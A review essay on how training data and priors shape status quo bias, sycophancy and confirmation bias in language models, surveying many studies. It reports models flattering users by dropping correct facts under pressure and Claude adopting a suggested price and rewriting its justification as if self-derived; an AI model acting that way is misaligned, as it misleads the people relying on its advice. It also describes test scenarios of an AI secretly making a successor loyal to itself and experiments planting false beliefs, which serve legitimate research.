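In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in *Environmental Research Communications*, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested 11 models for status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. They used 54,888 prompts about cars, recipes, home heating and policy. The University of Waterloo publicised the study in October 2026 in *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change*.

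The policy questions were the most tightly controlled. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a question in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should stop during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot says no. In another version, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The chatbot again says no, which means it now supports the pause it opposed in the first version.

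Each of the 24 scenarios ran as a new plan and as an existing one, with the cost set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six models. On average, the models supported 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones. Only 6.2% of the variation came from differences between models, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

The researchers also report that the odds of support were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. In *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, DeWeerdt (2026) describes this as models being 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping existing plans, but the rate of support only about doubled.

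The university's announcement says that chatbots tend to recommend what is common or popular, which would suggest a learned prior for the common option. The policy questions do not test this, because the plan is the same in both versions. How often the training text favours pausing turbines therefore cannot explain the difference. The models must be responding to the statement that the plan already exists.

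The models may have learned this response from people. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), which surveyed a large sample, people who read that a town layout designed for walking and cycling was only planned rated it lower than those who read that it was already in place. A model that imitates human writing could reproduce this preference without any prior for particular policies.

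A tendency to answer "no" would also explain the turbine example, because the chatbot said no to both questions. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models tended to prefer inaction in moral dilemmas, and to answer "no" even when a question was reworded so that "yes" meant the same thing. Asking whether to keep the pause, instead of whether to repeal it, would distinguish a preference for "no" from a preference for the existing plan.

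Caution added in post-training is another possible cause. Developers may have rewarded models for avoiding advice that could do harm, and a new policy may look riskier than a familiar one. Asking a base model and the assistant built from it the same questions would test this explanation.

Some preference for existing plans is sensible. Repealing a policy has its own drawbacks, and an existing policy may have survived scrutiny that a new proposal has not. Wynes remarks that favouring the status quo might be very good for other subjects, such as proven medical advice. All of these causes could contribute to the gap between 70% and 34%, but nobody has worked out how large a gap a well-informed adviser should show.

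The questions about cars come closer to testing a learned prior. Models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where they sell very well, than to users in Canada. In both countries, however, the models recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. This may be because training text is always somewhat out of date and describes an earlier market. Models were also 4.1 times as likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, a result the researchers call tentative. Such a person may already have a charger at home, which would make the advice reasonable.

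Models showed no strong sign of status quo bias when recommending recipes or home heating. About 40% of the suggested recipes were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of the heating recommendations were for heat pumps. If models generally favored the most common option, the bias should have appeared in these subjects too.

The researchers wrote the queries themselves and meant only some of them to sound like everyday questions, so the study can't show how often real users receive such advice or act on it. The stock experiment was even further from normal use because models had to choose between buying and selling, and could not suggest holding the stock or ask about the client's goals.

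*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on 30 business scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in a detail meant to be irrelevant. Five scenarios were about escalation of commitment, people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already invested in it, and another five were about confirmation bias. All seven models leaned the opposite way from people on both sets, but with so few scenarios, neither reversal was statistically reliable.

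Anchoring, the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has just seen, was the only bias that clearly ran in the same direction as in people. More reasoning did not reliably reduce it. An instruction to restate the numbers before answering reduced it in all five anchoring scenarios, but the reduction fell just short of statistical significance.

### Suggested prices

*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, by Cohen and Hage-Youssef, also examines anchoring. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to act as pricing strategists and recommend a price for a product that cost $12 to make. The prompts suggested prices from $10 to $160, attributed to an intern, a manager or a reputable consulting firm. The suggestion came either before or after the model's first recommendation. They collected more than 350,000 recommendations.

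Both models gave less weight to a suggested price as it became less plausible. Claude also gave more weight to more credible sources, as an unbiased adviser would. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the source's credibility mattered mainly when the suggested price matched the one it would have recommended anyway.

Timing had the largest effect. Once Claude had made a recommendation, it often adopted the suggested price after a single follow-up that repeated the price and its source. It then rewrote its justification as if it had worked out the new price independently. GPT-5.4 Mini changed its recommendations more cautiously.

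When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude to reconsider, and the suggested price was plausible but very different from its own, Claude either matched the suggestion exactly or stayed close to its original recommendation. Weighing the suggestion against its own estimate would more likely have produced prices in between. Among conversations that were still unresolved, Claude kept rejecting the $10 price after repeated pressure in 87% of cases, but kept rejecting the equally indefensible $160 price in only 19%.

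A consulting firm may know something about the market, so moving towards its suggestion can be rational. Repeating the suggestion adds little evidence beyond a hint that the user has reasons for it. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also made the product information vaguer or left out costs and target margins. An adviser who knows less should rely more on other people's estimates, but the suggestions influenced the models about as much as before. The models therefore do not seem to have weighed the suggestions against the quality of their own information.

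The paper follows Kim and Torr in defining confirmation bias as reinforcing the assumptions in a prompt, but it also says that it adopts the view of Lee and colleagues, who define the bias as sticking to an initial judgement. When Claude replaces its own price with the user's, it shows confirmation bias under the first definition but the opposite under the second.

Ermakova, Firsov and Kamps (2026), in *Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses*, likewise use "confirmation bias" to mean a model's tendency to reinforce a premise in the user's question. They found this bias in five families of open models, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama. The models also favoured whatever came first or stood out in a prompt. Both tendencies may affect the response when a premise comes at the start of a question, so researchers need to vary its position to measure the effect of the premise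 itself.

### Separating the user's opinion from the model's own

A high rate of agreement does not show that a model defers to users, because the model may already share their opinions. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about subjects such as climate change, feminism and abortion. The chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. But 199 of the opinions favoured the cause in question and 134 opposed it, and some chatbots may have supported these causes anyway.

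To separate the two influences, an experiment can cross them. The researcher first measures what the model recommends when the user expresses no opinion, then has users argue for and against each recommendation. Suppose that a model on its own recommends buying stock A 80% of the time and stock B 20% of the time. The results might look like this:

| Stock | User favours buying | User gives no opinion | User favours selling |
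|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 4% |

Changing the user's opinion moves the recommendation by 56 percentage points for each stock. Changing the stock but not the user's opinion moves it by 36 points, which is the effect of the model's own prior. The model favors both the user's opinion and its own prior, so the two effects oppose each other when the user disagrees with the model.

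These are the percentages that Bayes' rule gives if users are right six times in seven. If users were right only half the time, the model should stay at 80% and 20%, and any change would be unjustified agreement. If users were nearly always right, the same change would be too small, and the model would be overweighting its prior. Researchers therefore need to state how reliable the user is, as Kumaran and colleagues did for their adviser.

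Tests of moral advice have used part of this design by telling the same story from both sides. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites the ELEPHANT benchmark, on which 11 models in 48% of cases supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. A model that judged the conflict consistently would support only one side, unless the two accounts gave it different facts.

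Training can make a model more consistent in some respects and also more easily swayed by the user. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning on moral arguments that it scored itself. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of pairs before the training and 6.6% afterwards. But it also became more willing to accept a user's framing, and sided with whichever party told the story.

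*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that when users stated a wrong belief without any argument for it, models agreed in 63.7% of cases on average. The user's claimed level of expertise changed any model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points, although models that treated a user's opinion as evidence should trust an expert more than a beginner. Claude did distinguish between sources in the pricing experiment, where the suggestion came from a third party and the prompt included the source's job.

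BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly persuade popular models to abandon established scientific facts about the climate. The models' learned priors presumably favoured those facts, so the models gave up their priors too easily rather than holding to them too firmly.

### Whether base models already agree with users

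Researchers have often blamed models' agreement with users on reinforcement learning from human preferences, since people may give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. Earlier evidence on base models was mixed. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that pre-trained models already agreed with users' opinions, but the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist could not reproduce this with OpenAI's base models. A later study found that increasing model size and instruction tuning both increased agreement.

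*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared the training stages of three open model families, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Base models agreed least with users' opinions. Agreement generally rose most during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example replies, before any training on preferences. However, base models already tended to accept a user's framing of a problem and often gave up correct answers under pressure.

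The last result needs a control. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and its second answer doesn't depend on its first. After a correct first answer, its second will still be wrong 40% of the time, whatever the user says in between. Base models also write some incoherent replies, which can make their agreement with opinions look lower than it is. The researchers therefore recalculated the base models' scores using only coherent replies.

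*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) includes the missing control. The researchers insert a moral verdict as the assistant's earlier reply, then follow it with a user's opinion, a bare challenge or a neutral remark. They test both possible verdicts, so they can also distinguish agreement with the user from persistence in the earlier answer. They ran the test on 741 model checkpoints, 504 of them from pre-training.

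Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a stated opinion and a challenge such as "Are you sure?" act through different parts of the network. A base model could therefore be sensitive to one and not the other, so they need separate tests.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training can also make models give way more often when challenged, even if the training examples have nothing to do with agreement. In the tests, models answered factual questions and then faced challenges such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The effect depended on which other model had written the training examples.

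Some agreement nevertheless appears long before post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* cites an experiment on OLMo-2 in which the model began, within the first few billion tokens of pre-training, to favour answers suggested in the prompt. Preference training cannot have caused this. The model could be imitating its dataset, in which a writer who suggests an answer in a question often goes on to confirm it.

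## Experiments that change the training data

A tendency that appears within the first few billion tokens of pre-training must come from pre-training, but researchers cannot tell from its timing which feature of the text produced it. Correlations between how often items appear in the corpus and how the model behaves cannot identify the cause either, because frequent items also differ from rare ones in other ways. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers have to vary it in the training text, train otherwise identical models on each version, and compare the results. Changing only the prompt cannot isolate this effect, because the model's learned priors stay the same.

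### What a telling test needs

An experiment can show that a statistic causes a behaviour without showing that the behaviour is biased. Dataset imitation and the rational use of a prior both predict that a model will write a phrase more often if the phrase appears more often in its training data. To show bias, the test prompts need to contain evidence against the frequent pattern, and the experimenter needs to know how strong that evidence is.

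Suppose a researcher invents a town and trains two models on documents that name its river. For one model, 90% of the documents call the river the Zell and 10% call it the Orm. For the other, the split is even. Both models are then given a prompt with evidence that is 20 times as probable if the river is the Orm. The table gives the probability of "Orm" for three kinds of reasoner. The second reasoner updates by only the square root of that factor, and the third copies writers who accept half of all such corrections.

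| Reasoner | Trained on 90% Zell | Trained on an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 69% | 95% |
| Overweights its prior | 33% | 82% |
| Imitates writers who accept half of corrections | 50% | 50% |

Only the imitator gives the same answer after both kinds of training, and Bayes' rule distinguishes the other two. But in real text, writers may resist corrections to familiar claims more, in which case an imitator would also respond to frequency. So the researcher should also vary how the writers react to corrections while keeping the frequencies fixed.

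### Making one form of a sentence more common

English speakers say "She donated the books to the library" but not "She donated the library the books", although "She gave the library the books" is fine. Some linguists explain this by statistical preemption, in which learners who repeatedly hear the usual form learn to avoid the alternative. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* by further training a small version of GPT-2 on sentences with altered frequencies.

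A word's surprisal is −log₂ of its probability given the words before it. A model's preference for the usual form is the average surprisal per word in the unusual form minus the average in the usual form. The table shows how this preference changed for ten verbs, averaged over five training runs.

| Change to the training sentences | Change in preference for the usual form |
|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 bits per word |
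| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 bits per word |
| Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 bits per word |

The shift was only +0.03 bits for ten other verbs whose training sentences were balanced, so the frequencies caused the larger shifts. Since one bit is a factor of two in probability, the largest shift made the unusual form's words about 1.7 times less probable, on average, relative to those of the usual form.

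The asymmetry rules out a model that tracks only the ratio between the two forms. Tripling either count changes that ratio by the same factor, in opposite directions, so the two effects should have been equally large. Guo and colleagues conclude that an established form suppresses the alternative. But they acknowledge that GPT-2's original training text already contained more examples of the usual form, so adding more reinforced an existing pattern, while adding examples of the alternative worked against it. Changing the examples of one verb might also have affected verbs with similar meanings, although verbs outside the experiment showed no systematic change.

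Imitation could also explain the asymmetry. A model that only predicts how people write would favour whichever form appeared more often in its training data, and the test sentences contained no evidence for the unusual form, such as an instruction to use it.

Guo and colleagues also compared verbs that have one dominant alternative form with equally common verbs that do not. In the larger LLaMA-2 7B, the preference for the usual form averaged 2.36 bits for the first group and 0.91 for the second. Having a dominant alternative thus mattered more than the verb's overall frequency. This fits the TrapQA results, in which the scientists' fame could not explain the models' errors.

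### Frequent associations and a decisive constraint

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) made a frequent association compete with an explicit constraint. They built on the latent key-task model, in which a familiar cue can lead a model to the wrong answer.

The researchers first tested how keywords in a prompt affect the model's choice between two scientists. They used 1,066 questions for which Llama-3.1-8B had shown that it could recall the decisive facts. They replaced the model's internal representation of a keyword, such as the name of an award, with an average representation and left all the other words in place. They then measured the change in the model's preference between the two names, defined as the log probability per token of the wrong name minus that of the right one.

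Removing a keyword shifted this score by an average of 0.45 for questions the model had answered wrongly and 0.50 for those it had answered correctly. Removing unrelated words of the same length shifted it by only 0.04 and 0.00, respectively. Individual keywords had a large influence, but no larger when the model was wrong. Many of them came from facts that distinguished the two scientists, so a careful reader would have relied on them too.

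When asked to describe each scientist, the model mentioned the keyword in about 40% of its descriptions of the scientist the keyword belonged to and about 7% of its descriptions of the other. This association was also about equally strong for right and wrong answers. But pairs of keywords that pushed the model towards different scientists were more common in questions it got wrong (19.3% of all pairs) than in those it got right (13.7%).

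The results above don't show where the associations came from, so the researchers also changed the training data. They invented 50 pairs of people and continued pre-training three small assistants on 40 sentences about each person. At the highest dose, 28 of one person's sentences linked them to institution B and 2 to institution F, and the numbers were reversed for the other person. At dose zero, both people had two sentences about each institution. The rest of each person's 40 sentences stated neutral facts.

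Each test prompt gave biographies of both people and asked for the person who had one fact and lacked another. Only one of them met both conditions, so this constraint decided the answer. Both biographies also mentioned the same institution, either B or F, so the institution could not distinguish them. The table shows how much the score moved towards the wrong person when training had linked the shared institution to that person rather than to the right one. The slope is the fitted increase from dose 0 to dose 1.

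| Model | Dose 0 | Dose 0.25 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 0.75 | Dose 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The slope was positive in all nine training runs, three for each model. This is good evidence that the frequency of an association in training can make an irrelevant word influence an answer. However, the size of the effect varied about tenfold between models, and the researchers trained only the last four layers of each model.

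Under Bayes' rule, a change in the prior moves the log score by the same amount however strong the opposing evidence is, so the result does not show that the models overweighted their priors. For a name of five tokens, Ministral's shift of 0.564 per token would multiply the wrong person's odds by about 17. If the prompt had favoured the right person by a million to one, the odds would still favour that person by about 59,000 to 1. The training counts could justify a larger shift, since odds of 28 to 2 and 2 to 28 differ by a factor of 196.

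A model would show an overweighted prior if it named the wrong person despite the constraint, and did so more often as the dose increased. Tong and colleagues report the change in preference in this experiment, but not the error rate.

Imitation is a less natural explanation here than in the verb experiment. The added sentences stated single facts, and none showed a writer ignoring a constraint. But half of them mentioned the fact before the person, so the models could have learned to write a particular person's name after an institution. A model that imitated writers perfectly would do this only where writers do, and a writer with both biographies at hand would normally name the right person.

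### When memory wins over a document

A model does not always hold on to a fact more firmly when the fact appears more often in its training data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 fictional people. They then gave each model a paragraph with altered facts, such as a new birthplace, and recorded whether it answered from the paragraph or from memory.

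The researchers trained some models on documents that each had one paragraph about a person. They trained others on documents with two differently worded paragraphs about the same person, so the model could use the first to predict the second. In some versions, they put random errors in 1% of the facts in the first paragraph. They also varied whether all the people appeared equally often.

| Training text | Answer when the prompt contradicts memory |
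|---|---|
| One paragraph per person | From memory, as the model never learned to use the prompt |
| Two paragraphs that always agree | From the prompt |
| Two paragraphs, with 1% errors | From the prompt early in training, increasingly from memory later |
| Two paragraphs, with 1% errors and unequal frequencies | From memory for the most frequent people, from the prompt for the rarest |
| Two paragraphs that always agree, with unequal frequencies | Mostly from the prompt, however confident the memory |

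In the last two rows, unequal frequency led models to favour well-remembered facts only if their training text had also shown that a document can be wrong.

This looks like a rational use of a prior. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99.9% to a remembered birthplace, then reads a document of a kind that is wrong 1% of the time. If the document names a different town, the odds that the memory is right are about 0.999 × 0.01 to 0.001 × 0.99, or 10 to 1, provided that mistaken documents and mistaken memories are equally likely to name that town. The model should therefore keep its answer. If the probability had been only 90%, the odds would have been 11 to 1 in favour of the document. A model that was imitating its training text would also keep its answer, because the later paragraph in that text always gave the correct fact.

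Unequal frequencies also helped the models stay able to use a paragraph about someone new. With 1% errors and equal frequencies, the models gradually lost this ability and ended with 31.5% accuracy. With unequal frequencies they reached 84.0%, presumably because the training data kept including people too rare to remember. A model can therefore ignore a document because it has lost the ability to use one, which an experimenter could mistake for confidence in its memory.

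Post-training can reverse a model's preference for memory over a conflicting document. Kim and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B answered from memory in 87% of conflicts before instruction tuning and 18% after. For OLMo-7B, the share fell from 55% to 21%. This helps explain why assistants in other experiments rarely kept a wrong answer when a document contradicted it.

How strongly a model learns a claim depends on more than how often the claim appears in its training data. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, and had Claude revise the documents in various ways. Revisions that made the documents more consistent and stated the false fact more directly considerably strengthened the models' belief in it. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions making the claims mattered much less. A rational learner would discount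 unreliable sources, so a model that discounts them too little may finish training with a stronger prior than its text justifies. It could then give the wrong answer even if it weighed a user's evidence correctly.

### Puzzle games with a known right answer

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, come closest to separating an overweighted prior from imitation. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles in which a player has to get past obstacles. For example, a key normally opens a locked chest four times out of five, but in a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. Every failure produces the message "nothing", and the player has to decide whether to try the key again.

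If a share v of the locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures is

π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ).

With v = 5%, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The player in the training games was a program that was given v and switched tools with exactly this probability. After training, the models gave the hammer 22% of the two tools' combined probability after one failure and 56% after two. Models that had seen a rule often enough differed from the formula by less than two percentage points on average. They therefore did not overweight their priors, even though the key had succeeded in most training games.

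The models changed their choice less with each failure for a rule that appeared in only 900 games than for rules that appeared more often, so more exposure did not make them more resistant to changing their choice either.

The player in these games was Bayesian, so an imitator and a Bayesian reasoner would behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers added a player who always kept trying the key until it had failed four times. They changed only who played the games, so the probability that a lock had changed stayed the same. In the training text, switches after two failures ranged from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000, depending on the mix of players.

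After two failures, the models chose the hammer about as rarely as the players in their training text did, even though it was still the better choice. Imitation alone produced this behavior, which looks like confirmation bias. To an observer, the models would seem to cling to a belief about the key despite good evidence against it. An overweighted prior about the lock cannot explain why they differed from the models that had updated correctly, because the facts about keys and locks were the same for both.

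The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding a model whenever it got out of the room. When the training games had shown enough switching, this made the models more likely to make the better choice, whether that was the key or the hammer. For locks that changed 5% of the time, the hammer's share fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when trying the key again was better, and rose from 56% to 77% after two failures, when the hammer was better. But when the training games had shown the switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. In those runs, reinforcement learning reduced the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half, because it can only reward actions that the model tries. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when it had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions.

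The models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 words, so they may not behave like large models trained on ordinary text. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried the puzzles on OLMo-3-7B, whose expectations about keys and chests come from real text. After one failure, the final assistant switched tools 95% of the time when its prior was weak and 74% of the time when it was strong. A rational reasoner would also switch less often when its prior was strong, and nobody knows the correct percentages for this model.

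### Swapping the instruction data

Retraining a large model on altered text is expensive, so Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied the finetuning data instead. They used two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They finetuned each model on each dataset, which they call cross-tuning, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, producing twelve models. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan.

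The researchers scored each model on 32 cognitive biases by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one designed to trigger the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model shifted in the same direction as people usually do, and a score near 0 means no systematic shift.

The researchers then tested whether models with the same pre-training had more similar scores than models with the same instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble other groups. Grouping the models by pre-training gave 0.104, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028. For versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned, the scores were 0.096 and 0.014. Pre-training mattered more in both cases, but even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped considerably.

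Two of the 32 biases, belief bias and confirmation bias, relate directly to learned expectations. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. The table gives average scores over three seeds for confirmation bias and for belief bias on valid arguments.

| Pre-trained model | Instruction data | Belief bias, valid arguments | Confirmation bias |
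|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-7B | Flan | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| T5-11B | Flan | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| T5-11B | Tulu-2 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

For belief bias, the direction of the score depended on the pre-trained model, whichever instruction data the researchers used. But neither model showed much of this bias before instruction tuning, when OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. If pre-training determined the direction, its effect became visible only after tuning. The original tuned versions of both models scored positive on invalid arguments, so OLMo did not generally reverse the human bias.

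All four averages for confirmation bias lie within 0.088 of zero, the range that Itzhak and colleagues treat as indistinguishable from no bias. Their general conclusion that cognitive biases originate mainly in pre-training therefore provides no evidence about the origin of confirmation bias.

Some scores also varied widely between seeds. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 had status quo bias scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 across the three seeds. The original T5 model tuned on Flan had scored 0.86 on this bias, but the researchers' own versions averaged 0.19. They had used a small sample of Flan and a less compute-intensive training method, which may account for part of the difference.

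OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training procedure as well as in training text, and any of these could make models with the same pre-training resemble one another. Even a stable difference between OLMo and T5 would therefore not show that a statistic in their training text had caused it. To test for a cause in the text, researchers would have to pre-train the same architecture on two collections of text that differ in one chosen feature. Itzhak and colleagues considered varying the pre-training text but ruled it out because of the cost.

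### Text about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pre-training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes the model behave badly itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. For two more, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems acted well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

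Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the system's developers or users intended. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of questions, but not those in a second set, which was based on textbooks.

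| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

These results are for base models, so post-training cannot have caused the differences. The documents about good conduct had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents did not cover. The documents about bad conduct had a small effect that did not extend to such situations. Random guessing between two options gives 50%, so a rate of 51% does not show a strong preference for misaligned actions. Because of the cost, the researchers trained each version only once, so small differences are harder to interpret.

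All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt calling for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on text about good conduct chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text, so the effect of the good examples persisted. But the model trained on text about bad conduct also ended up with a lower rate than the ordinary model, which shows that more pre-training text about a behaviour did not always produce more of it in the finished assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad conduct may make it easier to train away later.

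The timing of the documents mattered as well as their number. When the researchers added good examples only in a short final stage, the rate after post-training was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% for a model that saw about ten times as much of this text throughout training.

The effect could be a learned expectation about AI systems, imitation of a character, or both. Tice and colleagues combine the two in the term "alignment prior", which they define as the range of behaviours a base model draws on when a prompt asks it to act as a particular persona. Many of the added documents were news articles, research papers and textbook chapters that described AI systems from outside. To apply these in the test, a model had to learn something about AI systems in general and use it when writing as one, rather than just copy an assistant's lines. But the prompt explicitly assigned the role of an AI assistant,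 and a model that predicts what such a character would choose is imitating it. Most plausibly, the model learned an expectation about AI systems from the documents, and the prompt led it to act out that expectation.

A further experiment suggests that this can happen with other characters. The researchers added stories about a virtuous entity whose name was a special token. When they told the model that it was this entity, it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. However, they had also filtered most AI text out of its training data, and filtering alone reduced misaligned choices in the main experiment, so the filtered model would be a fairer comparison.

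Researchers could separate the expectation from the role by asking a model to predict what another AI system would do, and what a human would do in the same position. If the documents changed only its predictions about AI systems, the model would have learned an expectation about them. If its own choices changed but its predictions about other systems did not, the documents would have affected the character it plays.

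Neither result would establish confirmation bias, because the test prompts contain no evidence against the model's expectation. Testing for it would require, for example, giving the model a reliable record showing that a particular system had always behaved well, and measuring how much the record changed the model's prediction about that system.

### What each design excludes

The table compares what each experiment rules out with the explanations that remain.

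| Experiment | Excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verb forms (Guo and colleagues) | A fixed difference between verbs, or a response to the ratio of the two forms alone | Rational use of a prior, imitation |
| Fictional people (Tong and colleagues) | Missing facts, earlier knowledge of the people, answer persistence | Rational use of a prior, overweighted prior |
| Fictional biographies (Kim and colleagues) | Unequal frequency as a sufficient cause of resistance to documents | Rational use of a prior, imitation |
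| Puzzles with a Bayesian player (Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues) | Overweighted prior | Rational use of a prior, imitation |
| Puzzles with added late switching (Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues) | A prior about the lock, whether weighted correctly or too heavily | Imitation |
| Cross-tuning (Itzhak and colleagues) | Instruction data as the main source of the differences between models | Training text, architecture, training procedure |
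| Text about AI conduct (Tice and colleagues) | Post-training as the cause of differences between base models | Learned expectation, imitation of a character |

The puzzle experiment is the only one that both varies the writers' reactions separately from the facts and has an exact standard for the right answer, while only the experiment with fictional people combines a range of training frequencies with a constraint that determines the answer. An experiment with small models should be able to combine these features in ordinary language. It could use the invented river, with writers accepting corrections in some training documents and repeating the old name in others. The prompts would state how reliable each source is, and the researchers would report both the probabilities and the number of wrong answers.

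## Where learned priors act inside the network

Altering the training data can reveal what produces a learned prior. To find out how the prior then affects an answer, researchers examine the network's internal state as it runs. This can address an objection to many of the experiments on prompts and ciphers, that a model may give the familiar answer because it misread the evidence. If the internal state contains the correct answer but the model still writes the familiar one, misreading can't be the whole explanation.

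### Reading intermediate states

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32. Each layer adds its own numbers to the list, and the running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

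The logit lens applies this final conversion after an earlier layer to show which token the model would rank highest if it stopped there. The result is approximate because early layers may hold information in a form that the final step can't decode. Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a value, such as a correct count, from the residual stream. A probe can detect information that the logit lens misses, but it may also learn the task itself or detect information that the model never uses.

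### Letters, ciphers and acronyms in Llama 3

*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on three tasks like those McCoy and colleagues had given GPT-4. The model had to count identical letters, decode words in which every letter had moved one place along the alphabet, and join the first letters of several words. Each question had one correct answer, but Llama did better when that answer was common.

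In the counting task, Llama was highly accurate on common lengths, such as multiples of ten, and scored 0% on most others. The researchers infer that Llama can count some sequences, but a model that only estimated the length and rounded to the nearest ten would also be right on multiples of ten. If lengths from 1 to 100 were equally frequent, such a model would score 10% overall, close to Llama's 11.5%.

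Llama's error on one cipher question is harder to explain as a misreading of the evidence. It decoded "jogjefm" letter by letter, correctly writing i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then gave the word as "infield" instead of "infidel". It may still have had trouble with spelling, since the two words contain the same letters and the model writes in tokens that often span several letters.

To measure the prior, Zhang and colleagues prompted Llama for an answer before giving it the coded word. They recorded its scores for the first tokens of many seven-letter words, which gave a prior ranking. They then gave it the real questions, used the logit lens to obtain a ranking at each layer, and compared these rankings with the prior one.

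Most layers correlated significantly with the prior either on all questions or on none. The researchers conclude that only certain layers encode the prior, so it might be separable from knowledge of the answer. The division between layers may look sharper than it is, because they counted only whether each correlation was statistically significant. In a ranking of 1,000 tokens, a correlation of 0.07 would be significant but one of 0.05 would not. A layer may also correlate with the prior without causing the errors.

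### Two attempts to reduce the prior's influence

The simpler intervention added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. The other fine-tuned the model on 2,000 to 8,000 examples, using a method that trains a small set of added parameters. No answer token in the test questions had appeared as an answer in the fine-tuning examples. If a test question had 43 letters, for instance, "43" was not the answer to any fine-tuning example.

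| Task | Original model | With the instruction | All layers fine-tuned | Best single layer fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 11.5% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 72.3% |
| Shift cipher | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
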